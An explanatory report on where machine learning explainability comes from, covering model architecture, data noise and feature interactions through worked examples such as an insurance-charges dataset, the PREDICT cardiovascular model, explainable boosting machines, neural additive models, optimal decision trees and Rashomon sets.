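# Sources of explainability in machine learning models: architecture, data structure and feature interaction

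## What does it mean for a model to be explainable, and where can explainability come from?

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns its inputs into its outputs. A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. Some of these functions are short enough to write on an index card, while others contain billions of numbers. Hospitals, insurers, banks and courts use both kinds, and the people responsible for the resulting decisions often need more than the output. A doctor may want to know whether a risk score has a sound medical basis, and a regulator may want to know whether a lender's model treats applicants lawfully. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the research field that developed to meet this need.

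### Features, labels and four kinds of model

One small dataset can illustrate most of the ideas. Each of its 1,338 rows describes a person with US health insurance, giving their age, sex, body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height, with obesity starting at 30), number of children, region, whether they smoke, and their medical charges for a year. Researchers use the dataset often. It is synthetic, although *A Bregman Perspective on Classification and Regression Trees* (2026) calls it real. *LiD-GLM* (2026) traces it to a textbook that says the records were based on US Census Bureau statistics. The dataset can therefore show how models behave, but not how much smoking costs real people.

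The input columns are the features, and the column to predict, here the charges, is the label. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs come close to the labels in the examples. Leblanc and Germain (2024), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, note that authors use the word "model" for the training algorithm, for the finished function and for a whole family of functions. From here on, a model is one finished function, and its architecture is the form it shares with the other functions in its family.

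Four architectures are the most important to know at the start. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. An additive model (also called a generalized additive model, or GAM) replaces each product with a curve that depends on one feature only, so the output is *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(BMI) + … A decision tree applies a sequence of yes/no tests, such as "smoker?" and then "BMI at least 30?", until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A neural network passes the features through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it.

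An unsigned worked analysis of the insurance data, *Collecting data, exploring and preparing the data*, fits a linear regression with these main coefficients: $257 for each year of age, $339 for each point of BMI and $23,849 for smoking, added to a baseline of −$11,939. For a forty-year-old woman in the Northeast who smokes, has no children and has a BMI of 30, a reader can check by hand that the predicted charges are −11,939 + 10,276 + 10,176 + 23,849, or $32,362.

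### Explanations have an audience

Whether that list of coefficients explains the model depends on who is reading it and why. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. On their account, a model is explainable if some representation of it is accurate, can be understood by the audience and meets the purpose. An actuary checking for errors may need only the table of coefficients. A policyholder who wants to know why her premium rose probably needs two sentences of plain English, because the table does not help her even though it is accurate.

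*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) defines explainability in terms of details or reasons that make a model's functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. Taken literally, this definition would allow an explanation that is clear but false. Merry and colleagues rule this out by requiring explanations to be accurate.

An account of a model is accurate if it describes the model correctly, even if the model is wrong about the world. Merry and colleagues accept that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong". They also distinguish *explainable* from *explained*. A model is explainable if a suitable account exists, and explained once somebody has produced and verified that account. They propose verifying it by checking that it covers every part of the model and every way the parts combine.

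People can abuse a definition like this by picking a convenient audience, since almost any model is explainable to a specialist with unlimited patience. Merry and colleagues respond by requiring whoever claims that a model is explainable to name the audience, produce the explanation, and let that audience judge the evidence. They concede that their framework doesn't measure how good or useful the explanation is.

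### Interpretable or explainable?

Researchers disagree about how interpretability differs from explainability. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors distinguish sharply between the terms while others use them interchangeably. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe interpretability as a passive trait of a model and explainability as an active one, covering whatever the model does to clarify its workings. Leblanc and Germain treat interpretability as a property of the finished function and explainability as a family of methods. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, tie interpretability to a model's structure and explainability to the link between that structure and scientific knowledge. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, discuss the differences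 but then use the terms interchangeably.

These usages conflict in practice. Suppose an engineer inspects which patterns activate a layer of an image classifier. Leblanc and Germain would call this explainability, whereas Gambhir and colleagues would call it only interpretability until someone connects the patterns to knowledge of the subject. Practitioners do not all agree either, though 10 of the 15 interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) took interpretability to mean understanding a model's internals.

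This report uses the single term "explainable", in the sense that Merry and colleagues give it. A model is *inherently explainable* when its own structure provides the explanation, with no second model or method to approximate it.

The alternative is a *post hoc* explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The widely used LIME, for example, fits a small linear model to a complicated model's behaviour around one case. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) notes that this approach keeps all of the complicated model's accuracy, but warns that developers can end up, deliberately or not, optimizing for plausible but misleading explanations. People also give such explanations, and Lipton's example is admissions officers whose appeals to "leadership" disguise discrimination.

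An explanation can also be *local*, accounting for one prediction, or *global*, accounting for the model's behaviour in general. In the insurance regression the two are nearly the same, because smoking adds $23,849 to every smoker's prediction regardless of their other characteristics. In a neural network they can be very different. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, is strictly local, and Lipton points out that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

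### Lipton's three properties

Lipton divides transparency, which means that people can understand a model directly, into three properties. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The sum that came to $32,362 meets this standard, but the same kind of sum with ten thousand terms would not. Simulatability is harder to judge for decision trees, because the whole tree can grow much faster than the path to any one leaf. A balanced tree with 27 leaves needs at most five tests per person, but holding all 27 paths in mind at once is much harder.

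*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself, as a parameter of "$257 per year of age" does. A model with anonymous or heavily processed features is not decomposable, even if its formula is short.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For linear regression, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a unique solution, even on unseen datasets; Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) blurs the term by applying it to the procedure a model uses to generate its output, such as finding the most similar past case and copying its label. Lipton's original sense is more useful because the other sense overlaps heavily with simulatability.

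A model can have some of the three properties without the others, which is why Lipton refuses to call any architecture interpretable in itself. A regression on ten thousand features, for example, has full algorithmic transparency but no simulatability. Linear models often need heavily engineered features to match a neural network's accuracy, which makes them less decomposable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by these three properties.

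### Three sources, one dataset

Lipton's properties describe what a readable model is like, but not why one model turns out readable and another doesn't. This report separates three sources of readability: the architecture, the data (which features there are, what they mean and how noisy the labels are), and the degree to which features act jointly on the output. The report uses this division to organize the literature, and it is not an official taxonomy. Published classifications mostly sort explanation methods rather than properties of a model and its data. Mumuni and Mumuni, for instance, sort methods by whether they are local or global, while *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) sorts them by the stage of the workflow they address.

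The insurance data allow a change to each source with the others held more or less still.

One source of explainability is the form of the model. *A Bregman Perspective on Classification and Regression Trees* fits three decision trees to the same people and features, changing only the criterion used to choose the tests during training. The trees have 7, 22 and 27 leaves. The smallest is the easiest to read and the least accurate on people held back from training, while the 27-leaf tree has the lowest squared error. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about $4,720 for the smallest tree and $4,550 for the largest, a difference of 4 percent, though the paper calls the gap substantial. Twenty extra leaves reduce the error very little, at least on this one split of the data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) makes a more drastic change on the same dataset by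 averaging many trees into a random forest. Nobody can read that average, even though each tree in the forest is a set of plain tests.

The unsigned analysis keeps the weighted sum but adds the square of age as a feature, which lets costs rise faster later in life. R², the share of the variation in charges that the model accounts for, barely changes, from 75.1 to 75.4 percent, but the coefficient on age goes from +$257 to −$55. Predicted charges still rise with age, as they did in the previous model. When the two age terms are combined, an extra year adds about $100 at age twenty and $420 at sixty. But a reader going down the table would see the negative coefficient and conclude that ageing makes people cheaper to insure. Lipton describes a similar fragility in models of flu risk, where the association with vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the features include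 old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Recoding a feature can also make a model easier to explain. If BMI becomes a yes/no feature for obesity, a person needs to know only whether a patient is obese and whether they smoke, and can then look up the average cost for that combination in a table of four. This model has an R² of 76.3 percent, slightly higher than the original regression, which used nine numbers.

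The effect of noise on a tree's readability is harder to predict, because it depends on how training handles the noise. Suppose the charges varied more from person to person for reasons that no column records. A tree grown without pruning would add branches to fit this variation, making it harder to read but no more accurate on new people. A common pruning rule can have the opposite effect. It estimates each candidate tree's error on unseen cases, then picks the smallest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. Noisier labels tend to increase the standard error, which lets a smaller tree qualify.

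Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Smoking and obesity interact strongly in these data, as the average charges for the four groups show.

| | BMI under 30 | BMI 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | $7,977 | $8,843 |
| Smokers | $21,363 | $41,558 |
| Difference | $13,386 | $32,715 |

If the two differences were equal, one number would fully describe the effect of smoking. Because they are not, the $23,849 in the original regression describes that model exactly but fits neither group of smokers well. The effect also differs in relative terms, since smoking multiplies average charges by 2.7 in one column and by 4.7 in the other. *Modeling the Determinants of Individual Medical Expenditures* (Boughaleb, Yassine and Maoujoud) also finds a positive interaction after taking logarithms of the charges. It recommends health policies based on that finding,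 but synthetic records can't support such recommendations.

The forest contains the same pattern. For each person, Oh calculates the effect of smoking given that person's other features, then subtracts the average effect when those features come from randomly drawn people. The difference is about +$7,200 for obese smokers and −$8,800 for other smokers, and its sign changes at a BMI of 30.

The unsigned analysis eventually adds the interaction between smoking and obesity to the regression by hand. Two more coefficients, one for obesity and one for obesity combined with smoking, raise R² from 75.4 to 86.6 percent. This is about the same as the 86.4 percent of Oh's random forest, though only the forest was tested on people held out of training. The smoking coefficient, now $13,405, can no longer be read alone, because it applies only to smokers who are not obese. For obese smokers, the reader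 must add the interaction coefficient. A decision tree would avoid this step, because testing for obesity after smoking gives each group its own leaf.

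## How does a model's architecture make it explainable?

People often judge explainability by architecture alone. Enouen and Liu report in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability* that nearly all researchers consider additive models and decision trees at least somewhat interpretable. Merry and colleagues object that this consensus rests on intuition, which a regulator cannot audit. They propose a test that anyone claiming a model is inherently explainable can carry out in public.

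### The coverage test

The explainer starts by drawing the model as a computational graph. Each node is an input, a calculation or an output. Each edge carries a value from one node to the next, and the edges never form a loop. A node may compute any function, so such a graph can represent a regression, a decision tree or a neural network.

The explainer then divides the graph into pieces and writes an *annotation* for each one, consisting of a hypothesis about what the piece does and evidence that the hypothesis is true of the model. Suppose one piece of a heart-risk model computes β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ positive. The hypothesis could be that this piece produces a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age fifty. The evidence could be a short derivation showing that the slope, 2β₁(age − 50), is zero at fifty and the second derivative is positive. If the formula were too complicated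 for a derivation, the explainer could instead remove the piece and show that the U shape disappears. This is weaker evidence because an experiment covers only the cases tested.

Separating the hypothesis from the evidence lets one explanation serve several readers. A patient can understand the U-shaped curve without following the calculus, and a statistician can check the calculus. The separation also means that some common outputs of explanation software don't count as explanations by themselves. A list of feature importances, for instance, can be evidence for an explanation, but it contains no claim about what any part of the model does.

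*Structural coverage* is complete when the annotations of individual pieces, which Merry and colleagues call leaf annotations, account for every node. An annotation covers a node only if it accounts for all of the node's effects. In a graph where one input feeds two hidden units that both feed the output, an annotation of the route through the first unit covers that unit and the output. It does not cover the input, because the input also acts through the second unit, so structural coverage is two nodes out of four. When a node has two roles, the explainer may split it into two imaginary copies and annotate each role separately.

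*Compositional coverage* concerns how the pieces combine. Someone could know that one piece computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure without knowing whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks. Each junction therefore needs a composition annotation, with its own hypothesis and evidence. The annotations form a hierarchy, with the leaf annotations at the bottom and a single annotation at the top that covers the whole model from inputs to output. A model meets the criterion if both kinds of coverage are complete and every annotation is valid.

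### Four models under the test

A linear regression with five features is easily explainable. Each feature has one edge to the output, annotated with the feature's contribution per unit, and the coefficient is the evidence for that annotation. The only other annotation needed is a composition annotation showing that the five contributions are added together.

A regression with 10,000 features has the same kind of graph, and its leaf annotations are just as easy to write, but their composition is hard to explain. An annotation saying that all 10,000 contributions add up is true, but it doesn't tell anyone which features matter or why a particular prediction was high. Merry and colleagues call such an annotation "formally valid but explanatorily vacuous". It satisfies the coverage conditions but fails their definition of an explanation, which has to be understandable to its audience. Grouping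 the features might help. An explainer could combine age, sex and ethnicity into demographic risk, do the same for laboratory values and medications, and then combine the groups. This isn't possible if the features came out of an automated process and have no natural groups. Two regressions with identical architectures can therefore differ in explainability, depending on what their features mean.

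In a decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf gets an annotation of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this value". A strict reading of the coverage rule requires splitting nodes, because every test on the path has a second branch that leads elsewhere. The composition annotation is that exactly one path matches each case. Merry and colleagues consider decision trees explainable on this basis, provided someone can put each path into words.

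This is more lenient than their treatment of regression. Knowing that exactly one of 10,000 paths applies is as uninformative as knowing that 10,000 features add up, so a tree of that size should also fail as a global explanation. It would still explain a single prediction better than the regression, because the explanation would involve at most 14 tests (if the tree is balanced) instead of 10,000 terms.

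The last example from Merry and colleagues is a small dense neural network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output. It has 37 nodes and 336 connections (64 + 256 + 16). Because every unit in a dense network connects to every unit in the next layer, the wiring doesn't show where one function ends and another begins. Any subset of the connections might be a meaningful piece, and there are 2³³⁶ subsets, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹. Merry and colleagues conclude that the search for a decomposition is intractable. They are more hopeful about sparse networks, where a unit might connect to only 3 of the 16 units in the next layer, which would mark a natural boundary.

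The number of subsets does not support this conclusion. A linear regression with 336 features also has 336 connections, and therefore as many subsets, but nobody has to search through them because dividing the model into one piece per feature works. Blind search would fail with so many candidates, but the network may still have readable parts that a guided method could find. Researchers already look for *circuits*, small groups of units inside a network that together perform an identifiable task, and Merry and colleagues offer their framework as a formal basis for that work.

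Failing the criterion does not show that a model is unexplainable. Merry and colleagues explicitly introduce it as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that meets it is explainable, but one that fails it may still be explainable. Their formal definition of inherent explainability obscures this by using "if and only if", and their conclusion describes most dense networks as not explainable. Their argument supports only the more modest claim that nobody has yet produced a complete explanation of such a network.

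They also set no limit on how large or complicated an explainable model can be. A model counts as explainable if people can produce explanations of it that their audiences accept. This is sensible for a regulator, who can reject a model whose developer has not explained it. But a failed attempt to explain a model never shows whether the model is unexplainable or the explainer gave up too soon.

### A full explanation of a heart-risk model

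Merry and colleagues apply the test in full to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients aged 30 to 74 with no previous cardiovascular disease, 15,386 of whom later had an event such as a heart attack or stroke. It has 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms, with separate coefficients for women and men.

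PREDICT is a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the rate at which events occur at a given moment, and the model multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor, called a hazard ratio, for each risk factor. Multiplying hazard ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so the model computes a weighted sum η and converts it to a risk with the formula

risk = 1 − *S*^exp(η),

where *S* is the proportion of people at baseline who go five years without an event: 0.9832 for women and 0.9748 for men. These are some of the hazard ratios.

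| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional year of age | 1.078 | 1.070 |
| Current smoker, compared with never | 1.86 | 1.66 |
| Ex-smoker, compared with never | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Diabetes, at average age | 1.72 | 1.75 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 2.44 | 1.80 |
| Takes blood pressure medication | 1.40 | 1.34 |

A woman with average age, blood pressure and cholesterol and no other risk factors has η = 0, so her risk is 1 − 0.9832, or 1.7 percent. If she smokes, the hazard ratio of 1.86 raises her risk to 3.1 percent. If she also has diabetes, her risk rises to 5.3 percent.

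The explanation has 12 leaf annotations, one for each predictor. Four composition annotations group these into demographics, biomarkers, behaviour and other illnesses, and treatment. A global annotation describes how the four groups add up on the logarithmic scale before the formula turns the sum into a risk. A regression on 10,000 arbitrary features would lack this grouping. Because the effects add up on the logarithmic scale, a doctor who adds them as percentages will get the wrong answer. For example, smoking adds 1.4 percentage points to the average woman's risk but 2.4 points if she has diabetes, even though PREDICT has no interaction between smoking and diabetes.

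The annotation for blood pressure medication shows how an explanation of a model can become a claim about the world. Patients on this medication have a hazard 34 to 40 percent higher than otherwise similar patients. Merry and colleagues attribute this to doctors prescribing the drugs to people who were already at higher risk. That is very plausible, and a reader who didn't know it might conclude that the drugs cause heart disease. But the attached evidence is a coefficient, which confirms only the size of the association, and the reason for the association needs medical evidence.

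Merry and colleagues verified their own case study, and they invite readers to act as further verifiers. Several of the annotations do not survive checking:

- The hypothesis for smoking gives ex-smokers a risk 15 to 25 percent higher than people who never smoked. The hazard ratios beneath it, 1.09 and 1.08, mean 8 to 9 percent.
- For women with diabetes, the annotation gives hazard ratios of 2.04 at age forty and 1.43 at seventy. The printed coefficients yield 0.544 − 0.0223 × (age − 56.1), which works out at hazard ratios of 2.47 and 1.26. The effect of diabetes therefore fades with age much faster than the explanation claims.
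- The interaction between blood pressure and medication appears in two leaf annotations, one in the biomarker group and one in the treatment group. Adding up the groups counts it twice. For a treated woman whose systolic pressure is 30 points above average, this would make the hazard 12 percent too low.
- The composition annotation for demographics describes all of its coefficients as statistically significant, but the annotation for family history says that this effect is not significant in women.

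These mistakes are in the explanation, not in PREDICT, and anyone with the published coefficients can correct them. The published explanation fails because the criterion requires every annotation to be valid, but a corrected one would probably pass. The errors also show that a claim printed next to its evidence is easy to check, which is a practical strength of the framework. They show too that an explanation can have complete coverage, which Merry and colleagues score at 1.0 for both kinds, and still be inaccurate.

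The way they produced the explanation may account for some of the errors. The AI tool Perplexity drafted it after about two minutes of prompting and fifteen minutes of processing, and they spent about two hours refining the draft. They then reviewed it closely, but the paper has an unfilled placeholder where the number of hours this took should be. They wrote the annotations for academics who work with predictive models, and the case study doesn't establish whether New Zealand's doctors and patients can use them.

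### Additive models that learn their own curves

PREDICT gives each continuous feature a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Additive models allow any curve, and the GA²M, a generalized additive model with selected pairs, also allows some features to act jointly:

prediction = β₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

A reader can plot each *f*ᵢ as a curve and each *f*ᵢⱼ as a heat map. For classification, one more fixed function converts the sum into a probability.

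The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced together with free software. It learns its curves by boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous trees. An EBM restricts each tree to one feature, whereas ordinary boosting lets a tree use any features. It cycles through the features, making such small adjustments that the order hardly matters. It also averages models fitted to different random samples of the data, which makes the curves more stable.

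*Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) describes FAST, the filter that chooses feature pairs after the EBM has fitted its single-feature curves. For each pair, FAST divides the plane of the two features into four quadrants and fits one constant per quadrant to the errors left by those curves. It then ranks the pairs by how much this crude model reduces the error. In the insurance data, a pair such as smoking and BMI would rank high, because four constants capture most of the extra cost of being both obese and a smoker. The EBM then fits full two-feature functions only to the top pairs, ten by default.

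Accurate models of the EBM type can contain millions of trees, according to *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020). People can still read an EBM but not a random forest, because each tree in a forest may mix several features. In an EBM, all the trees that use only age add up to a single function of age. One curve shows that function completely, so readers don't need to look at the individual trees.

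An explainable boosting machine (EBM) keeps at least one term for each feature, even an irrelevant one, because training visits every feature in turn. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) points out that 300 features produce at least 300 terms, and that a model with hundreds or thousands of terms is much less transparent. A regression with 10,000 features has the same problem, with coefficients in place of curves. Terms for pairs of features add another complication. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) explains that, without an extra rule, there are many ways to divide the same predictions between single-feature curves and pairs.

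Even a short EBM can puzzle an expert. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses EBMs to control the output of wind farms and warns that their curves, though visible, may not fit what engineers know. It proposes training the most accurate model first and then letting experts remove or add terms, which lowers accuracy somewhat. By the definition Merry and colleagues use, the original model was already explainable, because even a strange curve can be accurately accounted for, but the wind farm engineers also want a model they can justify.

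### Neural networks with boundaries

Agarwal and colleagues built the same additive structure out of neural networks. Their neural additive model, or NAM, gives each feature its own small network, trains all the networks together and adds up their outputs. In one of their designs, each feature's network has layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, with 6,240 connections in total. That network is as dense as the 4-16-16-1 network and has about nineteen times as many connections, but it has only one input and one output, so a single plot shows everything it does. They stress that the plots describe exactly how the model computes its predictions.

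The NAM is the best evidence against judging a network's explainability by its connections. Merry and colleagues' framework can accommodate it, because an annotation can treat each feature's whole network as one piece and cite the plot as evidence. Unlike an ordinary dense network, a NAM keeps the features separate. This restriction reduces accuracy compared with an unrestricted network. On a dataset of Californian house prices, the NAM's typical error was $56,200, compared with $72,800 for linear regression and $49,200 for an unrestricted network.

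A plot that shows exactly what a model has learned may not describe reality accurately. Ordinary network units tend to learn smooth curves, so Agarwal and colleagues designed a unit that can learn sudden jumps. They trained neural additive models (NAMs) with both kinds of unit to predict deaths in intensive care. The two versions were about equally accurate, but one produced noticeably more jagged curves. Each set of plots showed its own model exactly, yet a doctor looking for a threshold at which a patient's risk jumps could have drawn different conclusions from the two sets. Agarwal and colleagues recommend training several NAMs and plotting all their curves on the same axes, so that readers can see where the curves differ.

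Giving every pair of features its own network requires much more computation as the number of features grows. Park, Kim and Kim (2026) calculate in *SCAN* that 700 features form roughly 245,000 pairs. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) addresses this by adding a layer that learns which features to keep. Park and colleagues go further by letting the model learn which features each of its building blocks combines, without limiting it to two, and have applied the method to 12,502 gene-expression measurements. This solves the computing problem but may make the model harder to interpret, since a function of four features can't be plotted on a page. Enouen and Liu describe a spectrum in which adding higher-order terms eventually lets a model represent any function but makes it harder to interpret.

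Designers can also build constraints other than addition into a network. Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, trained a network to detect students who "game" an algebra tutoring program through behaviors such as guessing repeatedly or extracting answers from the hints. The network learns only patterns of three consecutive actions. Penalties during training push every weight in a pattern towards 0 or 1, so that each pattern becomes a checklist, and the final layer flags a student if any checklist matches completely.

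The finished network has 132 patterns. It scored 0.319 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, close to the 0.330 of a model that researchers had built with an expert. Its explanation is complete in principle, because each pattern is a leaf annotation and a match with any pattern counts as gaming. But it is much longer than the expert model's explanation, which has only 13 patterns. The expert patterns that cover three actions have an average of 4.9 conditions each, compared with 12 in the network's patterns. None of the expert's patterns appear in the network. Someone can verify every prediction the network makes and still find it hard to say what kinds of behavior it classifies as gaming in general.

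All these designs guarantee boundaries before training starts. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) shows that a densely wired network can also acquire them through training. The method takes two data points and swaps the value of one feature between them. It then adds the network's predictions for the two original points and subtracts its predictions for the two swapped ones. If the network is additive, the result is always zero, so training penalizes results far from zero. The same calculation on the four average charges for smoking and obesity gives $19,329, meaning that smoking adds $19,329 more to the average charge for obese people than for others.

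On the Californian house prices, a mild penalty removed 91 percent of the interaction in a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, and its mean squared error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing almost all of the interaction raised the error to 0.470. The computational graph was the same in every case, so networks with identical graphs can differ greatly in how well plots of each feature explain their predictions. The mildly penalized network still has small interactions of every order, so its plots are approximations. Di Cecco offers an optional further step that prunes the connections between features and makes the network exactly additive. These results come from small networks on tabular data, and large networks for images or text may not keep their accuracy as well when their interactions are removed.

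### Trees optimised as a whole

Training matters just as much for decision trees. The standard algorithm, CART, dates from 1984 and is greedy. It finds the single test that best separates the labels, splits the data, and repeats this in each branch without reconsidering earlier choices. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that CART doesn't optimise any objective for the whole tree. Rudin argues that Leo Breiman, one of CART's inventors, therefore underestimated decision trees, because he judged them all by the ones CART could find.

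A greedy algorithm, which chooses one test at a time, can miss an accurate tree. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two yes/no features is "yes", and all four combinations are equally common. Either feature alone leaves an even split between positive and negative cases, so neither looks worth testing first. But a tree that tests one and then the other classifies every case correctly with four leaves. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that on some datasets a greedy tree does barely better than a coin toss while their method is almost perfect.

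The alternative is to search for the tree that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

The number λ is the penalty for each leaf in the tree. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf must correct at least 1 percent of the training cases to be worth including. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case, but two shortcuts help. Once the first test is fixed, the best subtree on one side does not depend on the other side, so the algorithm can solve the two separately and reuse any solution it has already found. It can also calculate the best score a candidate test could lead to, and discard the test if another is certain to do better.

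Babbar and colleagues add a third shortcut. They found that greedy choices harm a tree most near the root and little near the leaves, so their algorithm, SPLIT, thoroughly searches the first few levels, assuming greedy choices below them, and then improves the lower branches. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, SPLIT took about 10 seconds to get nearly the same result as a fully optimal method that took about 1,000.

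*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of the two approaches, covering 109 datasets. With the same maximum depth, optimal trees were more accurate than greedy ones on new data by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART, a greedy method, was very slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger. More data did not close the accuracy gap between trees with the same maximum depth. Without a depth limit, greedy trees caught up in accuracy as the datasets grew, but remained larger.

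The difference in tree size matters more for explainability than one or two points of accuracy. Babbar and colleagues cite user studies in which people better understood trees with fewer leaves. One of those studies also found that, among trees with the same number of leaves, people considered deep trees more interpretable than shallow ones, which suggests that limiting depth is a poor substitute for limiting the number of leaves.

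The word "optimal" can mislead, because it refers only to what the algorithm optimises. DL8.5, for example, finds the most accurate tree within a depth limit but does not penalise extra leaves. In the comparison in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), its trees were much smaller than CART's on a blood-donor dataset, averaging 24 nodes compared with 166. On a rice-classification dataset, its trees averaged 30 nodes, while CART's had 3, which is a single test with two leaves.

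## When does the data allow a simple and readable model?

A decision tree with one test, like the ones CART grew for the rice data, can be accurate only if a single measurement separates the kinds of rice well. Better training can help find a simple pattern, but it can't create one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her colleagues argue that datasets about people often contain simple patterns that predict about as well as anything can. They attribute this to noise in the outcomes.

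### Many models with nearly the same error

In 2001 Leo Breiman pointed out that a dataset often has many different models with about the same error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that gives four conflicting accounts of one murder. Researchers now call the good models a *Rashomon set*. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define it for a class of models *F* and a margin θ as every model *f* in *F* with

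error(*f*) ≤ error(best model in *F*) + θ,

where the error is the share of training cases that a model misclassifies. If the best tree of depth four misclassifies 28 percent of cases and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every depth-four tree that misclassifies at most 29 percent. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1 to 3 percent of accuracy as a typical margin. The *Rashomon ratio* is the number of models in the set divided by the number in the whole class, so if 50 of 1,000 possible models are good enough, the ratio is 5 percent.

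*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where readable models were about as accurate as black boxes, which are models too complicated for people to follow. The US credit-scoring company FICO released a dataset with 23 features for predicting whether people will default on a loan. The dataset was for a competition in explaining black boxes, because the organisers thought no readable model would be accurate enough. Boosted trees classified 72.3 percent of people correctly, an eight-layer neural network 72.2 percent, and logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, 73.1 percent. These scores varied by about two points between test samples, so the differences mean little. A decision tree with seven leaves and an additive model with 11 features both reached about 72 percent. The additive model contains no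 interactions, whereas the tree works entirely by combining features.

Rudin and colleagues also explain why a large Rashomon set should contain simple models. Suppose every complicated model has a simple model within distance δ, where distance measures how differently two models predict. If balls of radius δ fit into the Rashomon set without overlapping, each ball contains at least one simple model, and no two balls share one. A set with room for four balls therefore contains at least four accurate simple models.

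The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a simple model can always closely approximate a complex one. Rudin and colleagues defend it by pointing out that any collection of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree, which shallower trees can approximate. But the equivalent tree may be enormous, and a tree with seven leaves may not approximate it well. The FICO data show that such a small tree can work, but other datasets need to be tested separately.

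### From noisy labels to simpler models

Semenova and colleagues argue that Rashomon sets are often large because labels are noisy. Two people with identical features can have different outcomes. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on whether they find a job, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. Clerical errors also add noise. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that 8.0 to 38.5 percent of labels in real datasets are noisy.

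"A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise" describes four steps. Noise increases the variance of a model's loss, and higher variance makes models generalise worse from the training data. Analysts respond by choosing a simpler class of models, and a larger fraction of the models in that class perform well.

An example shows why the variance increases. When each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and each correct prediction as 0, a classifier with error rate *e* has a loss variance of *e*(1 − *e*). At an error rate of 10 percent, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance flips 20 percent of the labels, the classifier is wrong when it was wrong before and the label stays the same (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), or when it was right before and the label flips (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). Its error rate rises to 26 percent and its loss variance to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924. With 500 test cases, the standard error of the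 measured error rate rises from 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points. Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance also rises when noise affects some groups more than others or is concentrated near the boundary between the classes.

The next step uses a bound on how far a model's true error can exceed its error on the training data. For *n* training cases and a true Rashomon set of |*R*| models, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is a small probability, not a distance):

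true error − training error ≤ (2/3*n*) log(|*R*|/δ) + √((2σ²/*n*) log(|*R*|/δ)),

where σ² is the highest loss variance of any model in the set. Raising σ² from 0.09 to 0.1924 makes the square-root term 46 percent larger, and an analyst would need about 2.1 times as much data to bring it back down. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the actual gap grows. Semenova and colleagues therefore added noise to four real datasets and found that trees of a fixed depth did increasingly worse on held-out cases than on training cases.

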